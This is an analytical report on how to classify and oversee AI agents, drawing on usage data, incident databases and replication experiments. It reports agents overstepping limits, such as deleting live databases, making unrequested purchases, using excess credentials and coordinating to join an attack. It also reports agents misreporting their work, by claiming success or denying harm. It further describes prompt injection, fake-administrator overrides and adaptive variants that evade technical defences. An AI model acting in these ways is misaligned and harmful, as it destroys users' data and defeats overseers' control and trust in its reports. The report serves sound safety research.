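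Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act rests on three assumptions: a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company's role is distinct. An agent that can add tools and adapt its plans weakens all three. Even when an agent is classified correctly, the duties that follow may suit it poorly. For instance, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but an agent that allocates scarce housing may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, with no single correct answer to measure against.

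Privileges would be a better addition to the law than autonomy levels, because they are easier to verify and don't change with the user's request. But they would not work well as a replacement for listed uses, because the law would no longer cover the read-only agent that ranks job applicants. A low threshold would also cover many ordinary coding agents, since most can delete something. A legal test would therefore need to specify both the privilege and the damage, such as irreversible changes to records that many people depend on.

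The Commission's existing powers let it add uses to Annex III and adjust the conditions for exemption, but a new class based on what an agent can access would probably need new legislation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that members of the Act's Advisory Forum considered agents in November as a possible subject for future advice.

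## What do usage data and incident records show about which agents cause harm?

Every scheme for classifying agents assumes that the property it sorts by, whether autonomy, access or purpose, is correlated with harm. To test that, researchers would need to know how often each kind of agent has caused harm and how much people have used it (its "exposure", in statistical terms). Drone regulators combine the two measures by expressing their safety target as deaths per flight hour. For AI agents, researchers have published some data on use and some on incidents, but these come from different systems and use different definitions.

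### How people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) that customers' agents made through the company's public API, which lets outside software use its models. Anthropic had its model Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. The risk scale runs from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm, so it measures the severity of harm but not its likelihood.

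| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys (possibly a security test) | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

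Most clusters had low risk scores, while autonomy scores varied much more. A few clusters scored high on both. An agent that checks whether a system is running works almost entirely alone but can do little damage, while one that fetches medical records on request can do real damage without changing anything. Anthropic chose these clusters because they were extreme, so they show that such combinations exist but not how common they are.

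The scores are also Claude's judgments and don't record actual harm. Anthropic treats them as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. A score of 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency looks low unless the trades were small or simulated, and Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed them.

Anthropic estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

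The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Rating one call at a time can miss harm that takes several calls. An agent might read a private file in one call and request a web page in the next, though each call could look harmless by itself. Claude might rate a command to delete a record without information on whether the company had a backup. Anthropic left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual agent like B could be missing from the study.

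The autonomy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends partly on who is using it. New users approved none of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did the same in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them seem to watch the agent instead of approving its actions. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. The number of people who use Claude Code is therefore a poor guide to how much unattended work it does.

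Anthropic's sample covers only its own models. *How are AI agents used?*, by Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, has a wider scope. It covers 177,436 tools that developers have published for agents, all built on the Model Context Protocol, and separates those that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads.

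Most action tools supported work of medium consequence, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions grew quickly. Stein judged consequence from a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. A tool that can empty a customer database might therefore get the same modest consequence score as the office job it supports.

These figures show that agents can change more things than they used to, but not that they do more harm. Downloads count installations, and Stein could not see whether anyone used a tool afterwards or what permissions they gave it. Download data existed for only a fifth of the servers, the programs that package the tools. Software development tools accounted for 90% of downloads, so the figures mostly describe what programmers were trying out.

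*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products, using public information and correspondence with developers, and places them on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often operate at levels 3 to 5 once a company deploys them.

Eight of the 30 agents in the index had known incidents or reported security concerns. The other 22 are not necessarily safer, because outsiders can find more problems when a company publishes more about its product or when more people examine it. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of its safety entries, and it is also one of the eight agents with reported problems.

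### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Ranking agents by the number of incidents can mislead. Suppose a database contains 300 incidents with agents that ask before each change and 60 with agents that run unattended.

| | Agents that ask before each change | Agents that run unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the database | 300 | 60 |
| Runs in the same period | 100 million | 2 million |
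| Recorded incidents per million runs | 3 | 30 |
| Share of harmful failures that reach the database | 1% | 50% |
| Harmful failures per million runs | 300 | 60 |

Agents that ask for approval before acting have five times as many recorded incidents as unattended agents. But people use them 50 times as much, so their rate of recorded incidents is only a tenth as high. If journalists report about half of the failures of unattended agents and only about 1% of the failures of agents that ask, then the agents that ask actually fail about five times as often for the same amount of use.

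For real agents, nobody knows the number of runs or the share of failures that reach an incident database. Runs may not even be the right unit. Agent B makes one run a night but may change thousands of records, so its exposure would be far higher if researchers counted records instead. Comparing harm would also require the size of each loss.

### What changes as autonomy rises

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, whose entries draw on press reports. They coded 453 as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely on this division, with a score of 0.95, where 1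 is perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues identified 12 ways in which the interaction between people and agents failed, and one incident could involve several of them. The percentages in the table are their counts divided by the number of incidents at each level of autonomy.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
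| People couldn't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| The user couldn't see what the agent was doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The agent went beyond what the user had asked for | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed an error before it spread | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Someone could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
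| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could undo or repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over repeated use | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Authority granted for one purpose spread to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| The user came to depend on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All 12 types of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, but often took different forms. Agents went beyond the request in 38% of incidents at each level. In one low-autonomy case, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could see the result and discard it. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card.

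In relative terms, the largest difference is in the time available to intervene. Of the 60 incidents in which someone could see a failure but not stop it in time, 54 were at high autonomy. This fits the idea that unattended agents need limits set in advance because a person may be too late. But the result is partly due to how Wang and colleagues defined high autonomy. They coded an incident that way when the user was not involved in each step, and such a user is less likely to be there to stop a failure.

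They draw no conclusions from the sizes of these groups, because the counts include only failures that became public and so don't measure how often each kind occurs. The incidents span ten years, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. Many of the low-autonomy systems were chatbots that only produced text, which would not count as agents under a definition that requires tools.

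The individual cases are more informative about how several properties combine. In one, a coding agent from Cursor deleted the live database and backups of another company, PocketOS, in about nine seconds. It used an access token issued for managing web domains, which also permitted deletion. The agent's speed and autonomy help explain why nobody stopped it. But without the excess permission, it could not have used that token to delete the database, and a backup beyond its reach would have made the loss much smaller.

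Excess privileges plausibly cause the worst accidents, and the mechanism is clear in this case. But incident databases don't record the days when an agent held a similar token and did no damage, so they can't show how much the token raised the risk.

### What researchers could not code

Wang and colleagues compared only one of these properties, autonomy, across all the incidents. They recognised that agents also differ in approval requirements, persistence, background execution and the scope of their actions, but incident reports rarely described these consistently enough to code reliably. The study therefore can't show whether autonomy predicts harm better than privileges do.

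Even the coding of autonomy is coarse. An agent that waits for a person to approve its plan and an agent that only sends a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although a person could have stopped the first before it acted. Feng and colleagues' scale gives these users different roles, but the incident data can't show whether that difference affects harm.

Comparing the usage data with the incident data doesn't show whether autonomous agents cause more than their share of harm. High-autonomy cases make up 35% of Wang and colleagues' incidents, and Anthropic found no sign of a person in 27% of tool calls, but these percentages aren't comparable. An agent whose user approves its plan counts as highly autonomous in the incident study and as having a person involved in Anthropic's. The incident study also covers ten years of press reports about many companies' products, while Anthropic's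 covers a few months of calls to one company's models.

### Autonomy and the chance that someone stops a system

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) used the AI Incident Database to examine whether anything stopped harmful AI systems. He had Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the same 1,400 incidents. Where their classifications differed, he used fixed rules and his own review to settle them. He also excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 80% of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system.

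| Kind of system | Incidents | Incidents with a stop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 17.6% |
| Assistive (helps a person decide) | 210 | 48 | 22.9% |
| Agentic (acts over several steps with limited supervision) | 120 | 38 | 31.7% |

The odds of a stop are the number of incidents with a stop divided by the number without. They are 38 to 82 for agentic systems and 155 to 728 for non-agentic systems, which makes them about 2.2 times as high for agentic systems. After Perez controlled for the type of harm, the ratio rose to about 3.1, because 81 of the 120 agentic incidents involved physical harm, which tends to be harder to interrupt than other harm at the same degree of autonomy.

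These figures predict how often a system is stopped once it has caused harm or nearly done so. They don't show how often systems cause harm, because the table leaves out those that ran without trouble. Agentic systems could cause harm ten times as often as other systems, or a tenth as often, and still have the same stop rates. Perez notes that the higher stop rate for agentic systems might reflect institutions' wariness of autonomous machines or the greater risks these machines pose, and that he can't tell which from his evidence.

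The results also depend on what counts as a stop. Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs inside the system. The others came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but excludes a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots days after one hit a child, because the harm was already complete. The distinction between these cases is hard to see. Regulators can suspend a driverless car's permit, so agentic systems may have a higher stop rate partly because many of them are vehicles.

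Perez also looked at what was missing in cases where a stop would have been possible but no one had provided for it. The legal authority to stop the system was usually missing for non-agentic systems, while the technical means was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems. Those 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other kind of system, so they give only limited support for building off-switches into software agents. A car that fails to detect a lorry in time has a different problem from B, whose owner could already cancel its login if someone were awake to notice that something was wrong.

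Another weakness is that autonomy was the least reliable of the study's descriptive labels, and Perez decided the contested cases himself. He also reviewed 24 incidents on which the two models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the coding in five. He reports that stops still became more common as autonomy increased when he used only incidents that both models had coded identically. The pattern in the database therefore seems fairly robust, but it covers only reported failures.

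### What an incident report would need to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives two reasons why public databases are poor at showing what caused an incident. Reporting is voluntary, and most reports leave out sensitive evidence, such as the agent's browsing history or the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. Without this evidence, an investigator may know that an agent leaked a file but not whether the agent misunderstood its user or followed a hidden instruction on a web page.

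Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into system factors (such as a badly written standing instruction), contextual factors (such as excessive access to tools) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). Investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools to tell these causes apart. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would have to start keeping this material before an incident happened.

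Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts on what to report after an attack on an agent. Their suggestions include the agent's permissions, tool use, memory reads and writes, and any tasks it delegated to other agents, as well as both the autonomy it had at the time and the autonomy it could have had. For example, an agent that normally asks for confirmation before deleting something may have a setting that disables this step.

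The EU AI Act's logging rules would supply only part of this. They require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules do not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Six months may also be too short to capture an attack that someone plants gradually in an agent's memory.

A report would need a separate entry for each dimension used to classify agents, so that the dimensions can be compared. The table combines these proposals with the fields that Wang and colleagues found missing from the two public collections, and fills them in for an invented failure of agent B.

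| What to record | Report on agent B |
|---|---|
| What started the run | A timer, at two in the morning |
| Where the agent ran and who could stop it | The company's cloud; the engineer on call |
| What it could exchange information with | The customer database, including text typed by customers |
| Permissions it held, and those it used | Held: read, change and delete any record. Used: all three |
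| Actions since a person was last involved | 4,200 |
| Points at which it had to ask | None |
| Time between the first harmful action and the stop | Six hours |
| What someone could undo, and at what cost | 3,500 of 3,800 lost records, in two days |
| Who suffered the harm | The company, and 300 customers whose records it lost |

Comparing the permissions agents hold with the ones they use is especially useful for choosing safeguards. If agents often cause damage with permissions their tasks don't require, companies could prevent those incidents by removing those permissions, without changing how independently the agents work. Companies would need checkpoints or limits on each run if the damage usually comes from permissions the tasks do require.

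Better incident reports would still not show how often similar agents work without trouble. Counting every run of every agent would be impractical, but medical researchers have a less demanding method, the case-control study, which compares how often people with a disease and a sample of people without it had some earlier exposure. A provider or a large company could likewise compare harmful runs with a random sample of uneventful ones from the same period, recording the same fields for both.

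None of the published studies allows a comparison between the properties of agents in harmful runs and in uneventful ones. Suppose the agent had a permission it did not need in 60 of 100 harmful runs and in 15 of 100 uneventful ones. The odds of an unneeded permission would be 60 to 40 in the harmful runs and 15 to 85 in the uneventful ones, a ratio of 8.5. Researchers could calculate the same ratio for unattended runs, or for agents that read text from strangers, and see which properties were still associated with harm after accounting for the others.

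Companies would have reason to resist sharing detailed logs, which can contain customers' personal data and trade secrets. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also warned that attackers could target the reporting system. In a case-control study, each company could keep its raw logs and share only the coded fields, but the study would still miss failures that nobody had noticed, which are probably most common where an agent runs unattended and nobody reads its log afterwards.

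## What do experiments show about why agents cause harm?

An incident report can name a cause, but nobody can rerun the incident without that cause to see whether the harm still happens. In an experiment, researchers can run the same agent many times with and without the suspected cause and compare how often harm follows. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University did this for publicly reported incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, using a method they call ROGUE-AI.

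### Rebuilding an incident without its cause

For each incident, they built two offline copies of the agent's surroundings. The incident copy contains the hazard that the report blames. The matched control keeps the task and whatever made the harmful action attractive, but lacks the hazard. A subtraction then gives the hazard's effect:

effect of the hazard = harm rate with it − harm rate without it

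In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. The agent was working during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software, and the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the live site and the agent's test work used the same database.

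In the rebuilt version, a user reports a broken search in a demo application. A programmer would normally fix the bug and run the tests, but these tests recreate a table in the live database, which wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The models differed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 further sessions.

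A program checks the final files and records to determine whether harm occurred. The agent's own account would be less reliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them, counting second attempts. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 replications. Another 23 reproduced it only with an older or weaker model, and 16 only after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail missing from the report. Most of the reports therefore describe harm that an agent can cause, though these five models readily caused it in only about half the cases.

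Across all replications, each of the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with only 2% for differences between models. This supports classifying agents by how they are deployed rather than by which model they use, at least among models of similar strength. Newer models may do somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident sessions in the 63 replications where it had usable results, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five models.

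### Most real-world harm involved no attacker

Wang, Alam and colleagues also sorted 199 incidents by setting and cause. Coding agents accounted for 67, more than twice as many as any other setting, though programmers also use agents heavily. Of the 72 incidents where harm happened in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Of the 89 demonstrations by researchers, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injections. The real-use count may leave out data theft that victims never noticed, but a company that prepared only for attackers would miss most of the recorded incidents in real use.

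The table shows how often the five models repeated the harm, for the six commonest causes.

| Cause of the harm | Replications | Harm rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a malicious or altered tool or package | 13 | 49–73% |
| It took a drastic step without a check that people would normally require | 19 | 29–44% |
| It left its assigned scope to reach its goal | 9 | 21–45% |
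| It acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 10 | 17–21% |
| It broke an explicit rule | 8 | 0–30% |
| It followed instructions hidden in outside text | 43 | 0–28% |

Prompt injection had low success rates, partly because these models recognised many published attacks. An attacker who supplied a tool succeeded much more often than one who planted text, because the user had asked the agent to install the tool and follow its directions.

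### Privileges, reach and connections

Many of the hazards concern what the agent could access. In September 2026, the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent's access to health portals, including one for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurer. In the replication, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 30 control sessions. The task did not require entering that area, so the result is fairly direct evidence that excess privileges cause harm.

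The Replit case is less direct. Its two copies differ in which database the tests use, so the agent presumably had the same credentials in both. A list of its permissions would not have shown the difference. Its effective reach changed because in one copy an ordinary step of the work touched live data.

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, working in supposedly isolated sandboxes, communicated through a message board that nobody had assigned to them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated only the first step, the use of the message board. They gave 70 agents a task and a configuration file that listed a message board. Half the agents lacked a key they needed to finish the task, and 11 of those 35 posted requests for it. When the file listed a read-only copy of the board instead, none of the 70 agents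 posted, although the original board was still running. In a separate run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. Removing a connection therefore looks safer than forbidding its use.

ROGUE-AI does not show whether privileges matter more than autonomy or initiation mode, because every session began with a user's task and the team added approval only as a defence, without testing it under different permissions. The team also chose cases in which an agent had reportedly caused harm or given an attacker what they wanted. The 18% to 33% failure rate therefore applies to situations already known to be dangerous and can't serve as an estimate for ordinary work.

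### Warnings, confirmation and technical limits

If an agent causes harm because it misses a hazard, a warning might help. For each model, the team tested this on 7 to 11 replications that the model had repeatedly failed.

| Change to the session | Harm rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
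| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| A note states the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | 1 session in 40, up to 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, with one harmful session in 40. In the Replit case, the full warning is that the tests drop the production database. A company that knows enough to write this warning could instead point the tests at another database. Warnings are more useful where the hazard has to stay, such as in a tool whose purpose is to delete things. They also don't work on every model. None made much difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which saw the hazard and acted anyway in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions.

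The team also tested defences taken from the incident reports and from vendors' fixes. To test some of these, it wrote adaptive variants that achieve the same harmful result in a form the defence might miss. These totals combine results from the five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
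| Technical limits, such as narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| A simulated user confirms actions | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The defences ran on different replications, so small differences between the rows mean little. Technical limits that checked only the form of an action did badly against adaptive variants. For example, one check blocked a list of web addresses, but the agent fetched the same data from an address that wasn't on the list. A tool whose description changed after a person approved it caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to the exact description.

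The perfect result for confirmation comes from a simulated user who approves only what the task requires. Real reviewers get tired and make mistakes, so this is closer to the best that approval could do. Confirmation did not consistently reduce the share of tasks finished. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence, but the other four models finished a larger share with it. These figures pool different tasks.

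### Two weeks with almost unrestricted agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied what can go wrong when agents have broad, persistent access. They set up six agents with OpenClaw. Each had its own virtual machine, email, a chat service, long-term memory and an unrestricted command line, and could rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

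In the eleven case studies, agents obeyed strangers, leaked private data, wasted computing resources and reported success when a task had failed. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed the whole email that contained it. Another disabled its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret, but the secret stayed on the mail server. The agents also resisted some attacks, including more than 14 attempts to override their safeguards with fake administrator commands.

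This is good evidence that such failures are possible, which is all that Shapira and colleagues set out to establish. They did not estimate failure rates or compare these agents with a group that had narrower access. The study also provides little evidence about agents that start themselves, because people initiated most of the actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

Shapira and colleagues judged the agents to be at about level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, because they could carry out tasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. An overseer who set tiers by that rating would have put these agents near the bottom, despite their almost unlimited access to their machines.

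### Experiments that vary permissions or approval

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing causes directly in *The Missing Boundary*. They tested five models on simulated office and technical tasks, and independently varied the pressure to finish, whether the agent could still see the limits on its authority, and whether it could carry out an unauthorised action. The agent could no longer see the limits when the program left them out of a shortened version of its history. The agent always had a safe way to finish the task.

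| | Limits still visible | Limits missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action impossible | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised action possible | 9% | 55% |

Each percentage is the share of 300 runs in which the agent broke its limits with a real effect. The zeros in the first row follow from the definition, because an agent can't complete an action that its surroundings don't allow. In the second row, an excess permission led to harm in about one run in eleven when the agent could see its limits and in more than half when it couldn't. Pressure raised the overall rate by only three percentage points. In ten other kinds of task, restoring the limits cut violations from 62% to zero.

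Rules worked far better in Ying and colleagues' study than in ROGUE-AI, where repeating them barely helped. This is probably because Ying and colleagues used rules about the dangerous action itself, such as waiting for a manager before restoring an old version of the software. A rule against changing live data doesn't help an agent that hasn't realised its tests will change that data. Removing the agent's permission to take the action works in both situations.

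Agents also use permissions they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between tools with different powers. Most sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, especially after a tool had failed. B's unneeded permission to delete records might therefore matter most when its merge tool fails.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older models a $1,000 limit on bank transfers. Llama 3.1 never broke the rule when it worked only as a chatbot. When it had a transfer tool and received ambiguous requests, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 85% of cases. A chat test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stay within its limits, although this experiment covered only one task.

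The evidence on whether asking for approval keeps agents within bounds is harder to interpret. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran the same models in different harnesses and counted actions beyond what the user had asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in between 1.1% and 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness, and the harness that asks before continuing had the lowest rates. But harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, and an agent that stops to ask may do less overall. The effect of stating the permitted scope was clearer, because the researchers compared pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they included that statement. Claude Code's rate was zero with the statement and 17.1% without it.

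In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents consulted the person they worked for in 31.8% of 6,864 runs, but in at least 214 runs they did so only after exceeding their authority. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) kept the agent's actions the same and varied how 113 people supervised the agent. The method of approval changed how many unwanted actions went through.

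The evidence on initiation mode is only suggestive. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for harmless-looking settings that would lead an OpenClaw-style agent to do damage. Scheduled runs led to unconfirmed harmful actions more often than direct requests did. However, the search program chose the settings, so the two groups had different instructions. Also, a simulated user was available to answer questions only in the direct-request runs, so the difference may come from that user's absence rather than from the timer.

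### An experiment to compare the dimensions

None of these experiments varies privileges, autonomy, initiation mode and connectivity separately in the same tasks. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could do this. For record-keeping agents like B, it might use these settings:

| Dimension | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Only what the task needs | Also permission to delete any record |
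| Autonomy | A reviewer approves each consequential change | Nobody approves changes |
| Initiation mode | A person's request | A timer, with the same instructions |
| Connectivity | Internal records only | Also messages from strangers and a way to reply |

Four factors with two settings each give 16 combinations. With 60 tasks and three runs of each, the experiment would need 2,880 runs per model, which would cost roughly $100 at the prices Wang, Alam and colleagues paid for the most expensive of their five models. Building 60 realistic tasks would be harder, but adding tasks would still be better than repeating a few of them, because most of the variation in ROGUE-AI came from differences between situations.

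The tasks should include ordinary work as well as reconstructions of past incidents. Some harm, such as merging the wrong customer records, must be possible with only the necessary permissions, or the first privilege setting would be safe by definition. The reviewer must respond equally quickly whether a person or a timer starts the run. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat the problem in *CONTRA*, where scheduled runs also lacked a user.

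The researchers would record attempted and completed harm, the number of records damaged, the cost of repair, any disclosure and the share of tasks finished. They could avoid some runs by using a method from *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), which replays the same model decisions under different permission rules. Replay shows which actions each rule would have blocked, but not what the agent would have tried next, so they would still need full runs.

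The results could also help choose a rule for combining ratings into a tier. The table gives three invented patterns for two of the factors.

| Harm rate with | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed permissions, approval | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Needed permissions, no approval | 3% | 1% | 20% |
| Surplus permissions, approval | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Surplus permissions, no approval | 6% | 20% | 20% |
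| Rule that fits best | Weighted sum | Product | Worst single rating |

In the first pattern, each factor adds some harm on its own. In the second, harm rises only when both factors are present, so either approval or narrower permissions would justify a lower tier. In the third, either factor alone causes the higher rate, so B's owner could reasonably reduce oversight only after adding both safeguards.

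## Does matching oversight to tiers work?

Putting an agent in a high tier prevents harm only if that tier's oversight works. Most schemes draw on the same few measures, which differ in whether a person gets involved before or after the agent acts.

| Oversight | How it would apply to agent B | Effect on a wrong deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system records every change | Helps someone find and repair it |
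| Sampled audit | A reviewer reads some of the merges every two weeks | Can reveal a repeated error, but only afterwards |
| Approval of chosen actions | B merges freely but asks before each deletion | Prevents it if the reviewer notices |
| Approval of every action | B asks before each change | The same, but with many more requests to read |
| No agent | Staff merge the records | Rules out the agent's errors, but not people's |

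*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) attaches measures like these to autonomy levels. A person approves each action at level 1 and a whole plan at level 2. At level 3, the agent acts alone within technical limits and asks before going beyond them. At level 4, staff watch for anomalies and can shut the agent down. Reavis advises companies not to deploy level 5, where the agent sets its own goals. A business owner can authorise level 1, but level 4 needs an executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review.

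In Reavis's scheme, people approve fewer of an agent's actions as its level rises, because the level describes how much freedom the agent has. Tiers based on harm instead require more approval in the higher tiers. A law that required human approval "at high levels" would make sense for harm tiers but would contradict the definition of Reavis's levels, where an agent that needs approval for every action is at level 1.

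### The Dayos case

Dayos, the automation firm in Singapore's framework, uses harm tiers. Its agent handles about 60% of IT tickets without an engineer and another 30% with an engineer's approval, and people handle the rest.

In the lowest tier, the agent proposes a fix and the user who sent the ticket accepts it or objects. The agent also records its reasoning and a confidence score for the auditor. IMDA describes the audits as "biweekly", which probably means every two weeks. Dayos may let the agent take on some of the top tier's work as safeguards improve.

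This is the company's own account, and the reported saving came from retiring its old ticketing software, so it doesn't show whether the tiers work. One boundary also looks doubtful, because "access requests" are in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although giving someone access usually means changing their permissions. The agent decides which tickets go to a person, so a ticket it misreads may escape review.

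### What tiers save, and what a sorting error costs

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes. Reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, more than a full day's work for four people. With Dayos's proportions, engineers would review only the middle 300 actions, which would take 10 hours. But staff would also have to do the top 100 themselves. At ten minutes each, that would add almost 17 hours, most of the time saved on reviews.

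The rest of the saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. If 1% of the 600 automated actions are irreversible, six a day go through without review, or 60 in ten working days. An auditor who then read a random 5% of the automated actions would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 60. Finding one might show that a type of action is in the wrong tier, but all 60 would already have happened.

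At $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2. Leaving 600 actions unreviewed saves $1,200 a day, or $200 for each of the six misplaced actions. The company saves money overall if reviewing those six would have prevented an average loss of less than $200 each. That is likely for meeting invitations, but less likely for deletions of customer accounts.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the share of actions to review as an optimisation problem. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *β* the extent to which unreviewed errors build on one another. The expected cost per action is then:

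cost = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

If errors don't build on one another, *β* is zero, and the cheapest policy is to review everything when the harm, *h*, is greater than the review cost, *c*, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do build on one another and *h* is smaller than *c*, the cheapest policy leaves a share of (c − h) / 2βh of actions unreviewed, as long as that is no more than 1. In one example, the harm is a third of the review cost, and the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed.

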